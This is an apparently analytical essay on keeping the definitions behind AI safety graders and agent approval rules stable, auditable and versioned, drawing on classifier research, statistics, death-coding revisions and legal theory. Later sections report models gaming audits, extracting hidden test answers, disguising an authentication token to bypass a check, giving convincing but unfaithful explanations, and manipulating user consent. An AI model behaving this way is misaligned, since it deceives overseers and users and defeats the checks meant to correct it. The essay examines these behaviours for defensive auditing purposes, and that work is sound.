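Suppose the agent deleted the $2,000 database in March without asking. That broke the rule, because the limit was still $500. An auditor who reviews the log in July and looks up the current definition will conclude that the deletion was reversible and needed no approval. Edward Meyman calls such retroactive reinterpretation "definition laundering". The term suggests bad faith, but this auditor just looked up the wrong version. The same mistake can make a proper decision look like a violation if the definition has since become stricter.

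Meyman's proposal, an unreviewed preprint, names four *invariants*, which are conditions that must hold at all times. In the case of the March deletion, they would work roughly as follows:

| Invariant | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Decision-bound semantics | The log entry identifies the exact definitions in force when the agent acted |
| Non-retroactivity | The June edit doesn't change the verdict on the March deletion |
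| Reproducibility | An auditor can repeat the March classification with the March definitions and get the same result |
| Drift visibility | The auditor can see that the meaning of "irreversible" changed between March and July |

To meet these conditions, Meyman would take a snapshot of the definitions, apply the rule only under an identified version, and bind each decision cryptographically to its snapshot. The company could do this by adding the dependency hash of "irreversible" to every log entry and signing the entry. If someone later falsely claimed that the $5,000 version was in force in March, its hash wouldn't match the one in the March log entries.

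Meyman also separates "enforcement semantics" from "living semantics". Presumably, the company can keep discussing and improving its working definition while the approval check applies a frozen one, and the improvements take effect only when the owner publishes a new version.

Reproducibility is the hardest of the four when the reader is a language model. The preprint aims for "deterministic audit replay" of components whose behaviour changes when they are fine-tuned or when the documents they retrieve change. But even an unchanged grader can give a different verdict on a rerun, and the host of the March grader may have withdrawn it by July. The company would need a copy of the grader's weights, its settings and everything it read about the case, and even that may not be enough to reproduce every verdict. Saving the original verdict with the evidence behind it is easier, but then an auditor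 can only inspect the decision, not repeat it.

Non-retroactivity also needs a limit. If the company discovers that its March definition was dangerously narrow, it should check which past actions the better definition would have covered. It can reclassify those actions as long as it keeps each original verdict and reports the new one next to it.

The preprint, now in version 1.4, sets out a specification and an architecture, and its abstract reports no trial of either. Meyman also has a commercial interest in the idea. *The Enterprise AI Governance Buyer's Guide*, from Meyman's company FERZ, tells buyers to treat a governance system as incomplete unless it binds each decision to the definitions in force. The guide does offer a practical test, which is whether an outsider can replay an old decision offline from files the system has exported. A buyer could try this on any product, including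 one from FERZ.

### Definitions supplied at use and definitions trained in

The company can link a decision to a definition only if the grader applied that definition. The way developers built the grader determines how a new version of the definition reaches it.

gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI released in October 2025, reads the definition each time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model receives a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how one applies to the other and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with separate parts for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A developer who edits a definition can use it in the next request without retraining the model, and can log a hash of the exact policy with each verdict.

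The guide mentions that a team can test alternative definitions on live users without retraining. This flexibility makes good records more important, because two definitions of "dangerous" are in force at once during such a test, and the date of a decision is no longer enough to tell which one applied.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn the definition in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers that fit each category. Other steps translate and rephrase these examples, disguise them with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and generate new attacks. The team then trains one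 classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

An edit to the constitution has no effect until the company generates new examples, trains new classifiers on them and deploys those classifiers. If the company publishes version 2 of a definition on 1 June but deploys the retrained classifier on 20 June, the old definition applies until 20 June. The record should therefore give the deployment date as the date the new definition took effect, and link the constitution to the training data and the resulting weights.

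| | Supplied at each use | Trained in |
|---|---|---|
| What an edit requires | New text in the prompt | New examples, training and deployment |
| When the edit reaches the grader | At the next request | When the new classifier goes into service |
| What identifies the definition applied | The policy text sent with the request | The constitution, training data and weights |
| Main risk after an edit | The model may ignore the new text | The old classifier may stay in service |

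Both developers have tested their systems, but on different tasks. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave fully correct answers for 46.3% of inputs, the smaller one for 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal version for 52.2%. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every one of several policies right, so a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score only about 48%.

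On a moderation dataset from 2022, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real violations with the share of real violations that the model flags. OpenAI tested the models with its current internal policies, but adapted one that had changed since 2022. The dataset's labels reflected the older definition, so some answers that were correct under the current one would have counted as errors.

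Sharma and colleagues' system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power to run. These numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's, because refusing disguised requests for weapons information is a different task from applying several policies to a text.

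Training may still give better accuracy on a fixed definition. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading the policy each time also takes more computing power. OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of the total computing power for some recent launches to this kind of reasoning.

The main question for versioning is whether a grader follows an edit, and none of those scores measures that. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested it in *LPG* by giving models a list of rules and content that broke one of them, then deleting only the broken rule. The verdict should then have changed from "unsafe" to "safe". It did in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when the model reasoned first. For DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built to apply supplied policies, the figure was only 36%.

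Deleting every rule lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points, so they weren't ignoring the policy altogether. But shuffling the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were developing a rival to DynaGuard. They didn't run these two tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, so the failure rates may not apply to it.

One explanation is that guard models learn fixed associations between certain content and the label "unsafe". *SingGuard* (2026) argues this and trains its model on the same content under different policies, recalculating the correct answer for each. Researchers have also begun to test how models handle policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model on one policy and tests it on others with different definitions of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) shows a model the same image under two policies that require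 opposite verdicts and gives credit only if both are right, so a model that always calls the image unsafe scores zero even though half its verdicts are correct.

High accuracy on a varied set of policies is weaker evidence. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) was right on 89.3% of 1,000 examples, each with its own policy. That suggests it can apply policies it hasn't seen, but the score doesn't measure the effect of changing one definition while everything else stays the same.

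Many systems combine the two designs. For risks such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to select the relevant content, and sends only that to the model that reads the policy. If a developer widens the definition of "self-harm" in the policy, the second model can apply the new text immediately. But it doesn't receive newly covered posts that the small classifier filters out, so the developer may have to retrain that classifier for the new version to take full effect.

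## Testing whether a definition is still read the same way

A version record identifies the text a grader should apply, but the grader may apply the same text differently after a model update. To check for this, a company needs *reference cases*, which are stored examples with agreed verdicts, to run through the grader again.

A reference case for "irreversible" has to include the facts that determine the verdict. "Delete the customer database" leaves out whether a backup exists and what restoring the data would cost. The set of reference cases also needs many cases near the boundary. In the experiments with coloured dots, people's verdicts changed mainly in the middle of the range, so a set of obvious cases could have missed the shift.

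People should agree on the verdicts before they see the grader's answers, because those answers might influence them. Reynolds (2026) followed this rule in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*. One test item gave a model two conflicting instructions about which colour word to output, then asked it to follow "the previous instruction". The expected answer was to point out the ambiguity, but all three models picked a colour, two of them blue and one green. This made Reynolds doubt that the expected answer was the only defensible one. Reynolds left the expected answer unchanged and plans to have reviewers reconsider it without seeing the outputs.

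Some cases need more than one label. In another of Reynolds's items, a model refused to reveal a dummy secret but repeated it in the refusal. A single label of "safe" or "unsafe" would have left out either the refusal or the leak.

### Certifying a term

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, describes a statistical test of whether two AI agents use a term in the same way. An auditor shows both agents the same events, such as posts to moderate, and asks whether the term applies to each one. An agent can answer yes or no, or stay neutral. The auditor records each answer and an identifier for the event in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, so an outsider can recalculate the result.

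The auditor then counts three things:

- $n$ is the number of events on which at least one agent answered yes or no.
- $k$ is the number on which both did.
- $c$ is the number of those $k$ events on which they contradicted each other.

The observed contradiction rate is $\hat{p} = c/k$. A small sample can make this rate look low by luck, so the test uses the Wilson upper bound, a cautious estimate of how high the true rate could be:

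$$u = \frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{k} + \dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{k}}$$

The value of $z$ sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. A term passes if $u$ is no higher than a chosen limit and its *coverage*, $k/n$, is no lower than a chosen minimum.

With 120 comparisons and a limit of 5%, a term with two contradictions passes, since $\hat{p}$ is 0.017 and $u$ is about 0.049. A third contradiction raises $u$ to about 0.061, and the term fails. Even if the agents never contradict each other, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass at this limit.

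The test rejects many good terms at this sample size. If two agents really contradict each other on 2% of events, the term will fail about 43% of the time. Bad terms rarely pass, though slightly more often than the paper's theorem implies. A term with a true contradiction rate of exactly 5% passes nearly 6% of the time, because the Wilson bound is an approximation. A company that tests hundreds of terms should expect a few bad ones to pass by chance.

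The paper's simulations use a coverage floor of 10%, which seems low for a safety rule. If one agent gives a verdict on 600 events, and the other is neutral on 540 of them and agrees on the remaining 60, $u$ is about 0.043 and coverage is exactly 10%. The term passes even though one agent is neutral on 90% of the events.

Terms that pass form a "certified core", and the agents may use only those terms for decisions on which they must agree. The auditor periodically repeats the test on fresh events and removes any term that fails, which the paper calls *recertification*. A removed term can return through *renegotiation*, in which the agent with more yes-or-no answers on record sets the meaning, the other agent adopts it, and the auditor tests the term again.

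Schoenegger and colleagues describe renegotiation as only a sketch, and the rule it uses to choose a meaning would work badly for safety terms, because an agent that confidently calls everything reversible would prevail over one that is sometimes unsure. Letting the definition's owner decide would be safer. A company also can't stop using "irreversible" when the term fails, because its approval rule depends on it. The company would need a fallback, such as sending every deletion and payment to a person until the problem is fixed.

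### One grader at two dates

The protocol compares two agents. A company could adapt it to compare one grader with its own earlier verdicts, though the paper doesn't test this. For example, the company runs the grader on 120 reference cases in January and stores the results. In June, it runs the cases again, counts the contradictions and applies the same limit. It should also keep January as the baseline in later months, to catch slow changes.

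Some of the contradictions will be random. At the 6.8% rerun rate that Weng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini, about eight of 120 verdicts would change, so the model would usually exceed a 5% limit even if the company ran it twice on the same afternoon. The company should therefore run the grader twice in January to measure this variation, or use the majority verdict from several runs on each date.

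A low contradiction rate can also miss a serious failure if the cases that matter are rare. Suppose June's grader calls every action reversible. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary actions, 30 of them irreversible, it contradicts January's grader only 30 times. The upper bound on the contradiction rate is about 0.040, so the term passes even though the approval rule no longer applies to any action.

Reynolds found a mild version of this in a real judge, mistral-small:24b. It agreed with Reynolds's own labels for task success on 77.8% of 54 outputs, more than the 66.7% it would have scored by always answering "success". But it never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds had given to 11 of the outputs. To catch such failures, the company should test the cases that January's grader called irreversible separately from the rest, with at least 52 cases in each group.

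Recertification draws new events each time, which is harder in this adaptation because both readers must be available. A company that has kept January's model can run both versions on actions from June, but if a host has withdrawn the old model, only the stored verdicts on the old cases remain.

### How well certification worked

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 events for the audit and 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. They added random noise to the verdicts, including a 1% chance that a verdict flipped between yes and no.

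| How the agents differed | Disagreement using all six terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| On some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly on every term | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Disagreement on certified terms stayed at about 2% throughout, but limiting the agents to those terms shrank their vocabulary. Even when the agents had identical policies, more than a third of the terms failed on average, which fits the high rejection rate calculated above. In the last row, 95 of the 100 runs certified no terms. This is the right result for agents with unrelated meanings, but it leaves them without a shared vocabulary.

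Another simulation introduced drift partway through. With the certified core frozen, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification removed the drifted term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, while the core shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation then brought the core up to 4.0 terms. Testing each term separately revealed the problem, but a company that tracked only the average across the core would have seen no breach, because 4.6% is below the 5% limit.

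The only test on real language models was small. It used two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, each fine-tuned on 150 examples with different patterns of labels. The test covered six content-moderation terms on 120 events, with the limit raised to 6%. "Benign" and "sensitive" passed, but "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed, so the agents were left without most of the words a moderator needs.

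On 50 further events, disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with the two certified ones. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% represents at most two contradictions. The result shows that the procedure can be run on language models, but it is very weak evidence for the size of the benefit. The researchers also created the divergence deliberately, so the test can't show how well certification detects divergence caused by an ordinary update.

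### Revisions that are meant to change nothing

Certification compares how different readers apply the same text. To test an edit, a company needs to compare the old and new text using the same cases and the same reader. Reynolds defines *taxonomy drift* as the share of fixed items that change category under a revision that is supposed to preserve the concept. Each item is a saved prompt and response. If the model wrote new responses, nobody could tell whether an item changed category because of the revision or because of its new response.

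For example, a company might reorganise its definition of "manipulation" and describe the edit as a clarification. Reviewers then classify 200 saved responses under the old and new wording, and 14 change category, so taxonomy drift is 7%. If those 14 had settled verdicts, the edit was a major version under the numbering rule proposed earlier, even though the company called it a clarification. The measure wouldn't apply if the company had announced that it was widening the definition, because the changes might then be intended.

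Reviewers also make mistakes, so not every changed category is due to the new text. Reynolds proposes first sorting disagreements into coding errors, differences in the information available, defects in the item, and real instability in the concept. Reynolds has defined taxonomy drift but not yet measured it. The pilot had 18 items and 54 model outputs, and Reynolds alone wrote the items and labelled the results.

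### Bridging two definitions

Official statisticians have much more experience with deliberate revisions. In a *bridging study*, they classify the same cases under the old and new definitions and measure the difference. In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10) for classifying causes of death. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000, and changed some of the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

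Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 that already had an ICD-9 code and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

$$C = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths assigned to it under ICD-9}}$$

The ratio was 0.6982 for influenza and pneumonia. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so a death certificate that lists pneumonia and a stroke now usually counts as a stroke death. The ratio was 1.5536 for Alzheimer's disease. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis and put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, while ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's.

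Without these ratios, a chart would show pneumonia deaths falling sharply in 1999 and Alzheimer's deaths rising sharply, even if only the coding had changed. The CDC, the US public health agency, therefore multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio before comparing it with 1999. If an area had 1,000 pneumonia deaths in 1998 and 720 in 1999, the raw figures would show a fall of 28%. The adjusted figure for 1998 is 698, so deaths rose by about 3%. A safety team could adjust its violation rates in the same way when it revises a policy.

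The ratio has a weakness that matters more for safety rules. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a ratio of 1.00 can mean that equal numbers of deaths moved in and out of a category. Here is how that might look if a company judged 500 actions under two versions of "irreversible":

| | Irreversible under version 2 | Reversible under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible under version 1** | 80 | 20 |
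| **Reversible under version 1** | 20 | 380 |

Both versions classify 100 actions as irreversible, so the ratio is 1.00. But 40 verdicts have changed, and if the 20 actions that no longer need approval are payments, the company may have a serious problem. It should keep the whole table and read the cases in the two cells where the verdicts differ.

The study's ratios reflect how people or software apply a definition as well as its wording. Viral hepatitis had a ratio of 0.8343, partly because of errors in the coding software. ICD-10 dropped the assumption that a crash on a road involved a motor vehicle, which gave motor vehicle accidents a ratio of 0.8527. The United States then decided to keep the assumption, and the ratio rose to 0.9754.

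Difficult cases are also the easiest to leave out. The software rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 records, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the preliminary results came out. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, describe a later file in which only 0.9% of 2,318,212 records lack an ICD-10 code. The file keeps and flags those records so that researchers can check whether leaving them out biases the results. A company that bridges two definitions should likewise keep the actions its grader can't classify, since many will be borderline.

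### When a model does the bridging

A company may want a language model to judge the cases under both definitions because people are slow, but the model may keep applying its own idea of what is unsafe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same prompts under a standard definition of safety and two altered ones. Under one altered definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, including a request for help with self-harm.

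The altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the models changed about 5% on average. A bridging study that relied on these models would have made the revisions look about a third as large as they were. The models were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, so high accuracy under a familiar policy doesn't show that a model is following the text.

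The models changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", though still less often than they should have. Most also did well with an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. They could evidently follow a new definition but had trouble when it conflicted with what they had learned about safety.

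Models do respond to some revisions, as the judges that Weng and colleagues tested did when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. These judges were reading records of agents' actions, and their training may have given them less fixed views about those than about self-harm or sexual content. Before a company trusts a model with bridging, it should have people judge a sample under both texts and check that the model's verdicts change on the same cases as the people's do. It could also use neutral labels.

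### Finitely many cases, many concepts

However many reference cases a company stores, more than one concept will fit them. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. It uses an invented operation called "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

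Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both addition and quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125, but a sceptic asks how they know they didn't mean quus all along, which would make the answer 5. Their past answers can't settle this, and any further rule they quote is open to the same question.

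According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the conclusion of the sceptical argument is that no fact about a speaker's "behavioral, mental or social life" determines what the speaker means. Kripke set out the argument without endorsing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

Even if there is a fact about what a grader means by "irreversible", a safety team can't establish it from 120 matching verdicts. The door log described earlier had the same weakness, since it fitted three translations of "open". The number of possible readings doubles with each new type of action that no reference case covers. If an agent gains ten such types, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to classify them that fit every stored verdict.

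One reply is that certification is meant only to put a bound on how often two readers will contradict each other on events like those in the sample, not to identify a concept. If the sample is random, it will probably reveal a quus-like difference that affects many ordinary cases. The bound doesn't cover cases the sample couldn't have included, so it no longer applies when the agent gets a new tool or moves to a new setting, which is when a company most needs new reference cases.

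Another reply comes from the "sceptical solution" that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein. The encyclopedia entry *Rule Following* summarises it as the view that people treat one another as meaning things by their words, and that "this ongoing practice is all that there is". On this view, whether someone applies a word correctly depends on a community that keeps comparing and correcting answers. A company can do the same by having the definition's owner rule on each new kind of case and adding the ruling to the set. The set will never be complete, but people will have decided the new cases openly, and later readers' answers can be compared with those decisions.

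Some Wittgenstein scholars reject the puzzle itself. According to the same entry, Baker and Hacker (1984) hold that Wittgenstein wanted to expose the oversimplifications that make rule-following seem mysterious, not to create a paradox. They may be right about Wittgenstein, but their reading wouldn't help an auditor who has 120 verdicts and a new kind of action to judge.

### Cases that leak or go out of date

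A stored case stops being a fair test if its answer gets into a model's training data. The model can then repeat January's verdict on that case while judging similar new ones differently, which makes its reading of the definition look stable when it has changed. Reynolds cites Haimes and colleagues (2024), who found that models' scores on public tests overstated their performance on new, independently built ones. Those were general tests, not reference sets for a definition, but the mechanism would be the same.

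A company can keep some of its test cases private and regularly write new ones of the same kinds. If a grader matches the agreed verdict on 99% of the old cases but only 90% of the new ones, it may have memorised the old ones. The new cases may also just be harder. To check, the company should give both sets to people, or to a model trained before the old set existed.

Cases go out of date as well. The Alzheimer's ratio came from deaths in 1996. The definitions stayed the same after that, but doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on certificates more often each year, which changed the mix of cases. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was already at least 1.69 for 1998 and might reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

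New words can have a similar effect on safety judges. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Explaining the new terms in the prompt raised the models' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, so a short glossary can help an old judge with new language. The company should still replace old cases gradually, so that each new set shares enough cases with the last one to compare their results.

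### Terms that pass separately and fail together

Certification tests terms one at a time, but safety rules combine them. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree about "high-risk". Even when the meaning of a phrase follows directly from the meanings of its terms, the errors add up. If a rule depends on three certified terms, each with a contradiction rate of 5%, the agents could disagree about at least one of them in up to 15% of cases.

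A company can fix this by treating the whole phrase as a term, or by directly testing the rule's final question, "Does this action need approval?" It needs to test only the phrases that its rules contain. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 100 terms make 4,950 pairs. The company should also keep the results for separate terms, because a failure on the final question doesn't show which word caused it.

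Context can also change how a term is read. "Sensitive" may cover different things in medicine and in politics. Testing with events from both fields can reveal a disagreement in either, but a certificate based only on medical events does not cover politics.

### Answers given only for the test

The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly. A model could keep a term certified by giving the expected verdicts during the audit, and then apply a narrower meaning. Schoenegger and colleagues reply that the model would have to recognise the audit, predict how its answers would affect what it could do later, deceive consistently across many events and then switch back. They think this is probably beyond current systems, but they didn't test it.

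Other evidence makes that assumption risky. A model that can extract a hidden test answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, might also find a file of agreed verdicts. Reynolds cites an OpenAI report of a model that split an authentication token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when it ran its program. Both models used multi-step plans to get around an obstacle, though neither was faking its understanding of a definition.

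A grader can also answer differently in a test unintentionally. It may give one verdict on a tidy reference case in a standard format and another on a long, messy log of the same action, just as changes in a prompt's wording or layout changed verdicts in the experiments described earlier.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest auditing at random times and holding some events back. A company could also mix reference cases into the grader's normal work, in the usual format, so that nothing marks them as a test. People could then recheck a random sample of the grader's real verdicts and compare the error rate with the audit's. If the grader errs on 2% of reference cases and 10% of real ones, the company can't rely on the certificate, whether the cause is deception, memorised answers or unrealistic reference cases.

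## Whether definitions should be fixed: the arguments and the experience of law

Versioning and reference cases help keep a definition's meaning the same until someone with authority changes it. Some people dispute this aim because the world that a definition describes changes. Lawyers have argued about this for much longer than AI developers have, and legislatures have found several ways to let some terms change while others stay fixed.

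### A 1925 phrase in a 2019 case

Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime, an interstate haulage company, under contracts that labeled him an independent contractor and required all disputes to go to a private arbitrator. When he sued over unpaid wages, New Prime asked the court to order arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Act exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. Many lawyers today would take that phrase to mean only contracts between an employer and an employee, which would have left Oliveira without the exemption.

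In *New Prime, Inc. v. Oliveira*, Justice Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should generally give a statute's words the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it. In 1925 a "contract of employment" usually meant any agreement to perform work, so the exemption covered Oliveira. The dictionaries from the period that the parties cited did not define the whole phrase, but they treated "employment" more or less as a synonym for "work". Courts and legislatures of the time also used the phrase for contracts with outside attorneys, and Congress had written "workers" in the same clause, not "employees".

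The wording of the exemption hadn't changed, but the meaning of "employment" had narrowed over the century, perhaps influenced by the newer word "employee". If the Court had adopted the modern reading, drivers like Oliveira would have lost a protection without any vote in Congress.

Gorsuch argued for keeping the old meaning because judges who freely gave old terms new meanings would risk amending statutes outside the procedure the Constitution lays down. They would also risk upsetting the expectations of people who had relied on the settled meaning. *Originalism and the Illusions of Objectivity* (2025) describes a similar attraction of fixed meaning in constitutional law, which is that it stops judges from "altering the constitutional bargain after the fact".

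These reasons apply fairly well to safety rules. If managers agreed to deploy an agent because payments would need approval, they relied on payments counting as irreversible. The supplier of a new grader has no authority to change that. Outsiders can hold a developer to a promise only if its words still mean what they meant when the developer made it.

Recovering an old meaning can be laborious, though. The Court consulted dictionaries published between 1891 and 1933, and *Originalism and the Illusions of Objectivity* argues that historical records are often inadequate for this purpose. A company that saves its definitions with dates and reference cases will have better evidence, at least for the cases it included.

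### Fixed meanings and changing facts

The theory behind this way of reading is the "fixation thesis", which is that what a constitutional provision communicates was fixed when it was drafted and ratified (Solum 2015, *The Fixation Thesis*). Solum thinks the same is true of communication in general. In a medieval letter, "deer" could mean any animal, so a reader who pictures only deer has made a factual mistake. The US Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence", which meant unrest within a state, not violence in the home.

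Solum separates this claim about history from the "constraint principle", the view that officials ought to be bound by the original meaning, which needs a moral or political argument. Someone can therefore accept that "irreversible" had a definite meaning in January and still think the company should use a different one now. Originalism is the family of theories that combines both ideas, and according to Solum, many of its opponents mainly dispute the constraint principle.

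The fixation thesis doesn't fix the outcome of every case either. The American guarantee of a free press dates from 1791, but it applies to the internet, which its drafters didn't foresee. Solum explains that the meaning stays the same while the facts to which people apply it change. A term with a fixed meaning can therefore cover different things over time. If a company installs and tests a new backup system, some deletions stop being irreversible under the same definition. The company should still record this, because in its monthly figures the change would look the same as a grader becoming more lenient.

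On Solum's view, a grader that starts to read "irreversible" more narrowly is misreading the definition, whose meaning stays the same. The approval rule still loses its effect, so fixation gives the company a standard for judging the grader but no way to make the grader follow it.

### Cases that nobody considered

Sometimes there is no original answer to recover. In a 1945 paper, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that seems to be a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The usual definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether this is one, because nobody made it with such creatures in mind. Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture*. It differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases now, and a rule could remove them by setting a height. Open texture is the possibility of new doubts that nobody can rule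 out in advance, however precise the definition is. (Solum uses the phrase for something else, terms that are unclear in several ways at once.)

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule were thinking of peace and quiet and had never weighed that against children's enjoyment of such a toy. If they had tried to settle every case in advance, the rule would have been more predictable, but they would have decided some cases without knowing what was at stake. Hart still thought rules were useful because most cases are clear, and he held that a rule needs clear cases to guide anyone.

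Suppose an agent gains the ability to post on social media and publishes a false rumour that it could later retract. A definition of "irreversible" written for deletions and payments may not settle whether the post needed approval. Whoever decides is partly making the rule, and looking up what the company meant in January won't help. Solum describes a similar area in constitutional law, the "construction zone", where the text doesn't settle the question and officials have to decide on other grounds. Originalists disagree about how large this zone is, and some deny that it exists.

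A legislature can also leave a term open on purpose. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with Gorsuch about Oliveira's case, but in a concurrence reproduced by FindLaw she added that Congress may design laws for changing circumstances. Her example was the Sherman Antitrust Act's phrase "restraint of trade". The Court had earlier found that Congress meant the phrase to have "changing content" and authorized the courts to oversee it. When courts extend or narrow the phrase without changing its wording, that isn't semantic drift, because Congress gave them that authority and they publish their reasons.

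### The specification trap

Austin Spizzirri of Belmont University makes a more radical case for openness in the April 2026 version of *The Specification Trap*. He sees the danger as *closure*, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs, and doesn't object to specifications as such.

Spizzirri bases the argument on three philosophical problems. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and there is no common scale on which to compare them. Third, a widely used AI system changes the world for which its developers specified its values. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For example, developers might address the first problem by collecting more data on people's choices. But those data contain the conflicts described in the second problem,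 and people express their choices in concepts that the third may have made obsolete. He admits that this doesn't prove that every possible fixed specification will fail.

He argues mainly against training an AI system to pursue a fixed representation of human values, and he accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a "tool system" with a limited task and outside monitoring. An agent that must get approval for irreversible actions is partly such a system, but it becomes less like one as it gains tools and works longer without supervision.

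### "Transparency" and "consent"

Spizzirri uses two examples to argue that deployed AI can change what value terms mean, which is the important claim for the study of definitions. The test that separated drift from an unsettled definition in the approval-list example applies here too. The meaning has changed only if careful readers, when the developers wrote the definition, would have agreed on a different verdict from the one readers give now.

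The first is the earlier "transparency" example, in which developers ask for clear explanations and the system learns to give convincing ones that don't reflect its real reasons. Spizzirri argues that the original specification couldn't distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones because the distinction didn't exist yet.

That last part is hard to accept, because people have always been able to give convincing reasons that weren't their real ones, and a careful reader at the start would have said that a false account of the system's reasoning doesn't explain its reasoning. The developers were probably using clarity as a sign of faithfulness, and it is no longer a reliable one. Something similar happened to the agent that watched a door, once the gap and the bolt no longer matched. If the developers had instead defined transparency as clarity alone, the false explanation would have met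 their definition all along. The definition would have failed to separate clear explanations from faithful ones, but its meaning wouldn't have changed.

In the second example, an assistant must get its users' "consent", which its developers understand as explicit approval, before it does anything important. The assistant then becomes part of its users' lives and builds emotional rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to help. The users begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri calls this manipulated consent and regards it as a new ethical category.

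Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts have long set aside agreements that one person obtained by abusing another's trust, so "explicit approval" was always too simple a definition of consent. But this case is less clear than the first, because nobody has lied and the assistant may not have intended to exploit anyone. Careful readers could well have disagreed from the beginning about whether such approval counts, so this is a case of open texture that somebody now has to decide.

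So neither word has clearly changed its meaning. Spizzirri's argument is stronger for a model that learned its definition from examples. If every clear explanation in the training data was also faithful, the model can't learn from the data which quality matters. People can reread a written definition with its purpose in mind, but the model may have learned only the sign, clarity, and not the faithfulness it indicated. Spizzirri's practical worry also holds, because a definition can keep its meaning yet stop serving its purpose.

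### Static and dynamic references

Lawmakers face a similar choice when a law relies on a standard that someone else maintains. They can use a *static reference*, which adopts one edition of the standard, or a *dynamic reference*, which follows whatever edition is current.

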